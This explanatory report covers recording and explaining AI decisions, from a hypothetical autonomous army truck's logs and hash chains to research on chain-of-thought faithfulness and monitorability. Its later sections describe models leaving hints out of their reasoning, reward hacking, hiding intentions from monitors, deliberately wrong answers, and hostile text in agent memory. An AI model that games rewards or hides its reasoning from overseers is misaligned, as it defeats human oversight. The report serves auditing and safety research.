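Time-stamps allow an investigator to put data from different devices in order. The scanner, camera, planner and remote operator's console should share one clock, and each record should show both when the sensor captured the data and when the software used them. If the camera's clock ran 0.3 seconds slow and the software recorded only one time, an investigator might match a classification with the wrong image. The Tempe car travelled about 6 metres in 0.3 seconds. Its operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and a communication delay made it unclear whether the car had already begun its planned slowdown.

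To replay one of the truck's decisions, as Debrief did for its simulated pilots, engineers would need the saved inputs, the exact program and weights, any random numbers the program used, and the state of the world model at the point where the replay starts. A single image would not be enough for software like Uber's, whose predictions depended on how long it had classified an object the same way. For software built from separate modules, Porter and colleagues suggest that testers work backwards from the final stage, varying the saved inputs until they find where the error enters.

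A replay cannot show everything that would have followed from a different choice. Porter and colleagues point out that a drone unsure of an object could move to get a better view, but recorded images contain only the views from its original path. Similarly, a car that brakes earlier sees the road from positions the original car was not in at those moments. Engineers need a simulation to fill in what the recording lacks. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking in time to prevent it. This is good evidence that the changes addressed the faults in the timeline, although Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail.

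### Showing that nobody has changed the record

After an accident, several people may have a motive to alter the data. Chained hashes make alterations detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. With a good hash function, even a tiny change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a chain, the program computes each record's fingerprint from that record and the previous record's fingerprint.

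A simplified example uses three saved numbers: the person score of 31 hundredths, the 4 minutes for the detour and the 15 minutes for stopping. The fingerprint starts at zero. For each number, the software multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new number and keeps the last two digits.

| Saved number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 31 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 31 | 03 |
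| 4 | 7 × 31 + 4 = 221, so 21 | 7 × 3 + 4 = 25 |
| 15 | 7 × 21 + 15 = 162, so 62 | 7 × 25 + 15 = 190, so 90 |

Changing the first number to hide the high person score would also change the last fingerprint from 62 to 90. With this toy formula, a forger could easily adjust another number to bring the fingerprint back to 62, but real hash functions make that practically impossible. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte fingerprints, which would add about 9 megabytes to the truck's 576 megabytes per shift.

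The chain protects the record only if somebody else holds a copy of a recent fingerprint. A forger with full control of the truck's computer could change a record and recompute every later fingerprint, leaving no visible break in the chain. If the truck sends its latest fingerprint to the depot every minute, the forger would have to change the depot's copy too. The depot's copy would also reveal whether someone had deleted the end of the file. But the chain cannot show that a record was true in the first place, because a faulty program that saved the wrong person score would still produce a valid chain.

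### Recording as part of the design

Porter and colleagues, also at the Institute for Defense Analyses, propose that nearly every military system with AI should have a "built-in infrastructure for recording data". It would include instruments inside the system and a secure way to send the data to testers and developers. They want the Pentagon to write it into the formal requirements from the start, because earlier software programmes that left data handling until later ended in chaos.

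They argue that systems must record themselves because people cannot record them well enough. Testers don't have time to write down the conditions of every trial, and they cannot see a system's intermediate steps. Their descriptions are too coarse. A tester might write "low shape in lane" for a hundred images that the classifier scores quite differently, which would make the truck's behaviour look random.

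Porter and colleagues say the minimum to save is the system's inputs and outputs. Also saving intermediate steps is better because they show where an error began, and software that passes meaningful results from one module to the next has obvious places to record them. In a single large neural network like PilotNet, it is unclear what else is worth saving. An army that wants to trace decisions therefore has to consider this when choosing a design. It may have to accept some loss of performance, since Porter and colleagues note that developers can find large single networks easier to optimise.

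The recording system also creates security risks. An enemy who could read the data might work out how the truck makes its choices, such as what sort of shape diverts it onto a farm track. One who could add false data might corrupt the truck's later training. An attacker could also get in through the connections that testers use to feed in artificial inputs.

### When the developer won't let testers look

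All of this assumes that testers can get the data. Porter and colleagues report that the programmes they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions. To protect their algorithms, the programmes also barred testers from attaching instruments. Testers therefore had to judge the software without seeing how it worked, although its developers could read the code line by line.

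Porter and colleagues want the Pentagon to obtain rights to the decision-making software, the learning process and the data they generate. They admit that this goes against developers' interests and that the Pentagon has failed to win such rights before. But they consider the alternatives worse: testing every possible situation, which is impossible, or having the armed forces accept an unknown risk, which they expect would lead to soldiers' deaths.

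Developers are reasonably concerned that a rival could learn a good deal from a detailed record, but they could still give testers partial access. The truck's decision record contains no program code or weights, so a company could share it without revealing how its classifier works. Testers could use the record to check the planner against the safety rule, but they would need the software itself, or at least supervised use of it, to replay the decision or find out why a tarpaulin scored 0.31 as a person.

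The Tempe investigators got much more cooperation than this, but they still relied on the company. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that studied the car's software: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback from which they built the timeline. Nothing in the published documents suggests that Uber changed anything, and the timeline reflected badly on the company. Investigators could also check the car's speed and other movements against Volvo's own recorders, which agreed with Uber's data. But Volvo's recorders held no classifications or predicted paths, so the investigators had only Uber's data for those.

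## How can a system that keeps learning account for its changes?

The supply truck's record for 12 March explains that morning's detour only in terms of the software the truck was running then. Suppose the truck makes forty more runs, and on the night of 11 April a learning update changes its classifier's weights. The next day it comes across another torn tarpaulin in the lane. The classifier gives the tarpaulin a person score of 0.03, below the limit of 0.05, so the truck drives over it.

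Both decision records are complete and correct. One shows a score of 0.31 and the other 0.03, but neither shows why the score fell. The second tarpaulin may have looked less like a person, or the classifier may have changed. To find out, an engineer can run both images through both versions of the classifier:

| Person score | Weights of 11 March | Weights of 11 April |
|---|---|---|
| Image of 12 March | 0.31 | 0.04 |
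| Image of 12 April | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The score depends heavily on the weights and barely on the image, so the update caused the change in the truck's behaviour. If the truck had overwritten its March weights, the engineer would have only the right-hand column and could no longer replay the original detour.

Old versions of a small network take up little storage. If the classifier has 5 million weights of 4 bytes each, a version takes up 20 megabytes, and a year of nightly versions comes to 7.3 gigabytes, about as much as 13 shifts of decision records. A language model with 27 billion weights of 2 bytes each would need 54 gigabytes per version. The Department of Defense guidebook lists dynamic learning as a separate challenge for testers. Keeping old versions solves only part of it, because they show that the software changed but not what caused the change.

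### The adaptation loop

Engineers often build self-adaptive software around a loop with four stages: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The stages share a store of knowledge, which holds the system's goals, its rules, and its models of itself and its surroundings. In the truck, this loop would run alongside the driving software and adjust it.

On the muddy farm track, the software reads the wheel slip, load and weather in the monitoring stage, and can save the readings. In the analysis stage, it compares them with its goals and can save which goal the truck is not meeting. In the planning stage, it picks a remedy, such as letting air out of the tyres for better grip, and can save the options and the predicted effect. In the execution stage, it applies the remedy and can save the command and the result. It can also save the versions of the shared knowledge before and after each change.

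The readings need time-stamps because some problems are visible only over time. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) uses the example of a hospital where patients with suspected sepsis should get antibiotics within an hour of triage. A snapshot of the ward cannot show that someone has waited too long, so the monitoring stage adds each new event and its time to a history.

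### Records for adaptations and learned rules

Verena Klös, a software engineer at TU Berlin, proposed a way to record such changes. Her proposal appears in Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel's *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Each of her adaptation rules has a condition, an action, and an expected effect with a time attached. Whenever the software applies a rule, it saves the trigger, the context, the chosen rule, the expected effect and the actual effect.

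The software can also learn new rules. If a rule repeatedly fails to have its expected effect, the software uses the past results to split it into narrower rules for particular contexts. If no rule covers a situation, the software tries out candidates in a simulation. In both cases it saves why it needed to learn and how it got the result. For a simulation, it also saves the fitness function (the formula for scoring the candidates) and the models it used, since those models will keep changing.

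For the muddy track, the two kinds of record might look like this:

| Question | Adaptation on 3 April | Rule learned that night |
|---|---|---|
| Why was it necessary? | Wheel slip was 18 percent; the goal is under 5 | No rule met the goal on a wet track with a full load |
| How did the software arrive at it? | Wet track, full load; Rule 7 says to lower the tyres to 4 bar | Simulated pressures from 2 to 4 bar; scored each on slip and tyre wear |
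| What did it assume? | Slip would fall below 5 percent within 3 minutes | The simulation's model of wet ground, as of 3 April |
| What was the result? | Slip was 11 percent after 3 minutes | Rule 7b: with a full load, lower the tyres to 3 bar |

The expected effect is the most useful entry. Without it, a reviewer who saw slip fall from 18 to 11 percent might conclude that the rule had worked.

Klös acknowledges that the trigger of an adaptation may not be its cause. For example, the wheels might have slipped because the tyres were worn, and a single record would not show that. She suggests comparing several records that led to the same adaptation. She considers the records clear enough for software engineers, but had not yet turned them into explanations for anyone else.

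Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and found only 24 that fitted their definition of a system that explains its own behaviour while in use. Most of the 24 were concepts or early prototypes. One, MAB-EX, changes the last two stages of the loop to build and deliver an explanation. The review excluded systems that only log what they do. This is reasonable for its purpose, but an accident investigator would find a good log more useful than an automatic explanation with no log to support it.

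Explanations can also go out of date. Some systems explain themselves with a separate, simplified model of how they work. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) points out that this model needs updating whenever the system changes through learning, self-adaptation or a software update, but leaves techniques for doing so to future work. MYCIN's explanation routines could also go out of date when programmers changed its interpreter, but a learning system may change as often as every night.

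### What changed the truck's mind about tarpaulins?

Anyone can read Rule 7b, but the April update to the classifier produced new weights rather than a rule. A reviewer has to work out the cause of that change from the training records the truck saved.

| Saved item | Value |
|---|---|
| Model versions | Classifier weights of 11 March and 11 April; learning program, settings and random numbers |
| Training episodes | 40 runs, including 9 detours around loose cloth; patrols found no person at any of the 9 |
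| Reward | −1 for each minute of delay; −1,000 for driving on when a person is in the lane |
| Test on 300 images of loose cloth | Person score above 0.05 in 282 before the update, 21 after |
| Test on 100 images of people lying down | Person score above 0.05 in 100 before the update, 93 after |

The reward is the number that the learning procedure is designed to increase. The truck lost 36 points for nine detours of 4 minutes each. The patrols had found only cloth that it could have driven over, so it would have lost no points by continuing. The penalty of 1,000 points never applied, because nobody lay in the road during those forty runs. Every cloth episode therefore moved the classifier towards lower person scores, and no episode had the opposite effect.

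The before-and-after tests show that this change led the truck to make far fewer needless detours, but that it would now drive over 7 of the 100 people. The record of the April tarpaulin doesn't reveal this danger, because driving over the tarpaulin was the right choice.

To confirm the cause, engineers could retrain from the March weights without the nine cloth episodes. If the person score stayed near 0.3, those episodes were responsible. Leaving out one episode at a time would probably show little, because the other eight would still move the score in the same direction.

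This gives a fairly short explanation of the training, but the new weights have no equally short explanation. Training typically changes almost all of the 5 million weights by small amounts. Restoring any one of them to its March value would hardly change the score. The fall from 0.31 to 0.03 comes from all the changes acting together, and they also affect the scores for sheep, puddles and people under blankets. A list of the differences would be exact, but it would have 5 million entries, none of them meaningful by itself.

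### Searching a long history

Software that learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting to earn more reward, may make tens of thousands of choices in training, too many for a reviewer to read through. *Event-driven temporal models for explanations* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2021) describes a searchable history built for such a case. Two simulated drones acted as mobile phone masts and learned where to hover to connect as many of 1,050 users as possible. At each step, the system could save what a drone observed, the estimated value of each possible move, and the move it made. Ten episodes of 2,000 steps with two drones gave 40,000 saved versions.

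The researchers tested how much of this history they could leave out. They ran three learning algorithms and asked for the average number of connected users in each episode:

| Steps saved | Versions | Storage (megabytes) | Time to answer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40,000 | 126 to 162 | 42 to 43 |
| Every 10th | 4,000 | 15 to 24 | 4.6 to 4.8 |
| Every 100th | 400 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 0.34 to 0.38 |
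| Every 500th | 80 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.08 to 0.09 |

The averages from every 10th or 100th step did not differ significantly from those from the full history, but the averages from every 500th step did. With only ten averages per algorithm, the test could have missed modest differences. Sampling also works better for averages than for single events, since if the truck saved only every tenth decision, it would probably have no record of the one that mattered.

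The history also helped to separate exploration from exploitation. A learning system sometimes explores by trying an action that it does not rate highest, to find out what happens. Exploration accounted for about 1.4 percent of choices with one algorithm, Q-learning, and about 8 percent with the other two. A reviewer would want to know whether the truck drove over the tarpaulin because it rated that option best or because it was experimenting. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues had to infer this by checking whether the chosen move had the highest estimated value, and they warn that ties between values could mislead them. The truck's software could instead record each time it experiments.

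A third search counted how often a user's connection passed from one drone to the other within three steps. The search took between 15 minutes and more than two hours, and found 1,784 such handovers with Q-learning, 590 with the SARSA algorithm and 82,176 with a deep neural network. The neural network also connected the fewest users, so the handovers gave its developers a lead to investigate. The paper also links Q-learning's good coverage to its having fewer handovers than the others, but SARSA had only a third as many as Q-learning. Engineers need experiments to confirm a cause that the history suggests.

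Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, offer tools for such experiments and test them on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, in which a learned program moves bikes between five stations. One method, Rewind, changes the program's earlier actions until it finds a past that would have led to a different choice now. It took 71 seconds per explanation on average, and the alternative situations it found were all physically possible. A neural network that generates alternatives directly took more than half a day to train and then less than a millisecond per explanation, but 18 percent of its alternatives were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for.

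Rewind works only if engineers can restore the system to an earlier state, and the researchers had to add that function to their simulation. These methods also explain only a single, finished version of the software. To explain a learning update, engineers would have to ask the same question about the versions before and after it.

### Agents that write down what they learn

Many agents built on language models learn without changing any weights. After a task, the model writes down a lesson, and the surrounding software puts that lesson into the model's prompt for later tasks. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) classifies this kind of learning separately from weight changes. In *NLPG* (2026), the model and the program stay fixed, and everything the agent learns goes into numbered versions of a written policy.

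A reviewer can compare two versions of such a memory line by line. If the truck had learned this way, the April change might have read "Loose cloth in the lane is harmless, so drive on." A commander could have seen the danger at once and deleted the line.

Other lessons look sensible but still do harm. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, studied agents that keep a "playbook" of their own lessons. One agent, which operated apps by writing code, had a rule to always give a concrete answer when marking a task as complete, but many tasks called for no answer. With rules like this in its prompt, the agent wrongly gave an answer on 69 percent of those tasks, compared with 37.5 percent without them. The model reviewing the agent's work had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It could see the agent following the rule, but not what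 would have happened without it.

Playbooks were also unstable. The same agent wrote three from the same training tasks, with only the task order and some random choices differing. Using them, it scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 on new tasks, compared with 78.4 without a playbook.

Pham and colleagues measure the effect of lessons by sorting them into eight blocks and switching each block on or off at random for every practice task. A block's effect is the average score with it minus the average score without it. Because the switching is random, the tasks with and without a block should otherwise be alike. Keeping only the helpful blocks and choosing the best of several playbooks raised the average score to 66.9, from 55.5 with whole playbooks. When the agents chose the lessons themselves, the average was 53.8. The method tests blocks because a single lesson rarely changes the score enough to measure,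 so a reviewer may learn which block did harm but not which sentence in it.

The record should also show where each lesson came from. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that hostile text stored in an agent's memory can redirect the agent's behaviour long afterwards. A note about safe roads deserves more trust if it came from a patrol than if the truck's agent copied it from a message of unknown origin.

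When a lesson turns out to be wrong, people need a way to remove it. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of an agent's whole memory every time it changes, so that users can return to an earlier one. On one benchmark, three small language models answered questions about an earlier state of affairs. They scored between 31 and 39 out of 100 when the system had restored the matching memory, but below 3 when the researchers left the memory alone and just told the models to disregard what had come later.

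Finding the right copy was harder. When users described the version they wanted in ordinary language, the system picked correctly only 20.5 percent of the time on one benchmark and 33.4 percent on another. Users can avoid this problem by giving a version number. *ChronoMem* also deletes the later versions after going back to an earlier one. An investigator would want those later versions, so the army would have to copy them first.

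### Small edits to the weights

Some changes to weights are compact enough to describe. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on a language model with 27 billion weights carried out household tasks in a text simulation. Between stretches of work, it studied its record and could edit its weights with a short program. In one session, it found that 1,366 of its 4,418 steps had ended without an action because its replies had reached the length limit. It looked in its network for a pattern that distinguished concise replies from cut-off ones, then used three lines of code to change one block of weights along that pattern.

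The agent's first attempts changed the wrong part of the network and then pushed in the wrong direction. It learned this by running edited and unedited versions on the same tasks with the same random numbers. The final edit also had to pass a test on 256 tasks withheld from the agent until then, where it cut the share of wasted steps by 6.3 percentage points. In three other sessions, the agent found no edit that survived testing and left its weights unchanged. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning, with a gain of 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems.

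A reviewer can answer most of the questions in Klös's scheme from the saved diagnosis, code and test results, whereas answering them for the truck's April update would take a good deal of investigation. But the reviewer still can't predict everything the edit will do from these records. On new household tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 41.6 percent to 45.2 percent after the edit. When Fan and colleagues compared the two versions attempt by attempt, they found that 15.5 percent of attempts had changed from failure to success and 11.9 percent from success to failure. A reviewer could tell what the edit was for by reading its three lines of code, but would need the tests to find out which tasks the agent now fails.

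## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku already had the answer when it gave its false account of how it added 36 and 59. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers could be a better guide to how it reached the answer, because that reasoning can influence the answer. It often looks like a decision record too, with options listed, some rejected and a final choice. But the model generates this text itself, and may leave out something that influenced the answer.

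Suppose the depot uses a language model to choose the truck's route each morning. The model receives the orders, the weather and four possible routes, and writes: "Route A crosses a bridge with a 20-tonne limit, and the loaded truck weighs 24 tonnes. Route B floods after rain. C takes 35 minutes and D takes 50, so choose C." These are good reasons for choosing C, but the model could have written the same text if it had chosen C because a note in the orders said a major preferred it.

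### Text that does some of the work

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes one token, adds it to its input and computes the next. Once the route model has written that the truck weighs 24 tonnes, it can use that line in every later step, so part of the calculation can depend on the written text.

Reasoning models are a newer kind of language model that developers train to reason at length before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains that this training mostly rewards the final result. It puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. The written reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as a plan to cheat.

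Researchers can test how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut short, reworded or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models and checked whether the answers changed. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that the effect varied substantially between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the right answer after such changes. A tester could try this on the route model by changing "24 tonnes" to "14 tonnes". If the model still rejected route A, either the sentence about the bridge was not the reason for the rejection or the model had gone back to the weight in the orders.

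Users often can't see a model's full written reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning and withheld the original. Anthropic's models could return the full text or a summary, and some left the reasoning out by default. A summary is also generated text, and it may omit details that an investigator needs.

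### The hint test

People cannot simply look up the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers plant one. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and save its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of the reasoning texts in those cases acknowledge the hint.

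The faithfulness score is the number of texts that acknowledge the hint, divided by the number of answers that moved to it.

To test the route model, engineers might choose 300 past mornings on which C was a poor route. They run the model on each morning, then again with the line "Major Reed thinks C is best" added. In 60 cases the answer switches to C. The reasoning mentions the major in 15 of these, so the score is 15 ÷ 60, or 25 percent. In the other 45, the reasoning cites distances and weather in support of C, although the model had used the same facts to choose a different route when the line was absent.

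The faithfulness score leaves out the 240 mornings when the answer did not switch. Across all 300 mornings, 45 decisions, or 15 percent, had an influence that the reasoning did not mention. A commander may care more about this percentage than about the score. A model that switched its answer on only two mornings and never mentioned the major would have a faithfulness score of zero, but its reasoning would leave out the influence on less than 1 percent of mornings.

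Some switches also happen by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the model would have switched to C on six of the mornings without the note, the note caused only about 54 switches, and the score would be nearer 28 percent. The test also covers only the influences engineers think to plant.

### What the tests have found

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), an early test of this question, added misleading cues to hard reasoning problems. For example, some prompts included worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and others attributed an answer to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

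Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two early reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. By Young's account, when a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

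Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including several current in early 2026, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Scores ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall score was 69.7 percent. Larger models did not reliably score higher.

The scores depended on the kind of hint and on which of two marking methods Young used. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other accepted any text containing certain telltale words and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

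| Hint | Answers that switched | Score from Claude Sonnet 4 (percent) | Score from keywords and panel (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's data include an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

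The professor's hint has the highest score in the keyword-search column and the second-lowest in the other, probably because many texts mentioned the professor without admitting that the hint had determined the answer. For example, "The professor favours C, but I will check" would pass the keyword search even if the model then did no real checking. Young compared the two methods with each other but did not check either against human graders, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

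DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8 percent in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. An army choosing a route model should therefore not rely on a published score, and would learn more by running the test with the kinds of notes that appear in its own orders.

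Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words acknowledging the hint. About 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts acknowledged it, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, but the prompts asked the models to select one option, which gave them little reason to discuss anything else. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn that a hint affected it.

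The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that contradict themselves on ordinary questions. A tester could ask the route model whether the northern road is longer than the southern one, then ask separately whether the southern road is longer. If the model answers yes both times and justifies each answer, at least one justification is wrong, and the model may have been inclined to say yes. In this study, reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

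### Monitoring does not require full faithfulness

Companies also use written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. This depends on the reasoning's monitorability, which is how well a reader can use it to predict or detect a behaviour of interest.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) distinguish monitorability from faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication might use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. The text is not completely faithful, but any reader who knows the fact can still follow it. But reasoning that contains everything relevant is no use to a monitor that cannot understand it. Guan and colleagues therefore care about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability. They consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement,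 and hard or impossible to measure.

This standard is sensible for catching known kinds of misbehaviour across thousands of runs, but less useful to a commander who has to account for one decision. A monitor could learn to predict that the route model will choose C whenever it writes at length about the weather, even if the major's preference was the real cause.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds of monitorability test, in which the monitor sees the reasoning but not the final answer:

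| Kind of test | What the monitor must find out | Example for the route model |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether an outside influence affected the answer | Did the major's note matter? |
| Process | Which steps the model took | Did it compare the truck's weight with the bridge limit? |
| Outcome | What the answer will be like | Will it claim to have checked a road report that is missing? |

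*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a measure called g-mean² for scoring such tests. It multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Suppose the major's note determined the route in 100 runs and made no difference in another 100. If a monitor flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

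In intervention tests, the researchers must first establish that the hint had an effect. They run each problem 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. If the route model chooses C in 3 runs without the hint and 18 runs with it, the effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The model would have chosen C in about 3 of those 18 runs anyway, so a good monitor should attribute roughly 15 of the choices to the hint.

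Chance can distort these results. If a hint has no effect, the measured effect will still be above zero on about half of the problems, and OpenAI's first method kept all of those problems. In one test of whether models deliberately gave wrong answers, monitorability seemed to fall late in a large training run. Guan and colleagues later found that in many cases the model had stopped giving such answers, so the monitor had nothing to detect. Their new method uses 60 percent of the runs to select problems where the hint clearly has an effect, and scores the monitor on the remaining runs. By this method, the results from late in training are too unreliable to report.

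*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors generally did better when the reasoning was longer, and that they did better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions. It also found that reinforcement learning, at the scale OpenAI then used, had not materially reduced monitorability. These results were encouraging, but they describe models from 2025.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an early warning based on whether a person could follow the text. This gives a lower bound on monitorability, because an automated monitor might be able to interpret reasoning that a person can't. The measure doesn't test whether the text is true.

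### Why long problems force reasoning into the open

Korbak and colleagues give a structural reason to expect that written reasoning will reveal something about how a model does hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, which computes each token in a fixed number of layers. Results pass directly only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters the network as new input. A long enough chain of successive steps must therefore pass through the text.

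As a simplified example, suppose a network has 60 layers and each can carry out one step. A problem with 1,000 successive steps then needs at least 17 passes through the network, because 16 passes allow only 960 steps. The model must carry its intermediate results from one pass to the next in written tokens, which it has to do at least 16 times.

Korbak and colleagues call this a necessity to think out loud. They contrast it with a propensity to think out loud, where models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. This propensity can also expose misbehaviour, as when some models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. But it is less dependable than necessity, because training or a change in circumstances could remove it.

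The necessity argument has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The argument shows that some information must pass through the text, but not that people will understand it. Models usually reason in ordinary language because they learned from human writing, and further training could weaken that habit. The text might also contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, while the rest stays inside the network. And some dangerous actions need very little reasoning.

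Choosing route C because a major likes it takes almost no calculation, so the hint test mostly measures propensity, and a low score does not refute the argument about long problems. Korbak and colleagues similarly object that faithfulness tests do not separate necessity from propensity and mostly use simple questions. But many influences that an overseer would want to know about are as simple as the major's note, and the structural argument gives no reason to expect those to appear in the written reasoning.

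*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges the argument on harder tasks too. It treats necessity as a matter of degree and argues that a monitor can miss what it is meant to detect even when the model needs written reasoning to do the task.

### Newer models need the text less

The protection also shrinks as models learn to do more without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability: what a model can do with no written reasoning, and controllability, which is how well a model can alter its written reasoning when told to.

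The first measure improved as models' perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Developers try to lower this number in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so ordinary improvements to models also let them solve more problems without visible reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for this link and wants every leading company to publish its own figures.

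OpenAI also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve unwritten reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling their written reasoning. The second finding complicates OpenAI's March 2026 report that models were surprisingly bad at this and became worse with more training after pretraining. The effect may depend on the models and the training.

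Neither measure tests monitoring directly. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability varied with the task. OpenAI acknowledges that its measures are imperfect, but concludes from the two together that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Direct tests on a 2026 model gave similar results. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes a fall in the amount of "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" in its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) adds that OpenAI found Astra could complete a "greatly expanded" range of tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning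 remained legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

Press reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its data through the same layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. In the simplified example, four loops through the 60 layers would allow 240 steps per token. The 1,000-step problem would then need only 5 passes, and the model would have to carry results forward through its text 4 times instead of 16.

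*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to test and report monitorability. OpenAI reported the decline but still released the model. Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

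Davies and Bearman break monitoring down into five conditions and propose something for developers to disclose about each:

| Condition | One way it can fail | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex problems | It reasons internally instead | Outside experts' access to the raw text and details of the architecture |
| People can read the text | It drifts away from ordinary language | A legibility score |
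| The text reflects the computation | It justifies an answer that the model reached another way | Faithfulness scores from several tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| The text adds to what actions reveal | It contains too little to help | The difference between monitors with and without the text |

A review of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 found that no company had reported on all five, but at least one had reported on each of the five. Most figures came from private tests that outsiders could not repeat. A buyer of the route model would need access to the raw reasoning to check any of these figures.

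Developers can also damage monitorability by accident. Penalising bad content in the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning itself.

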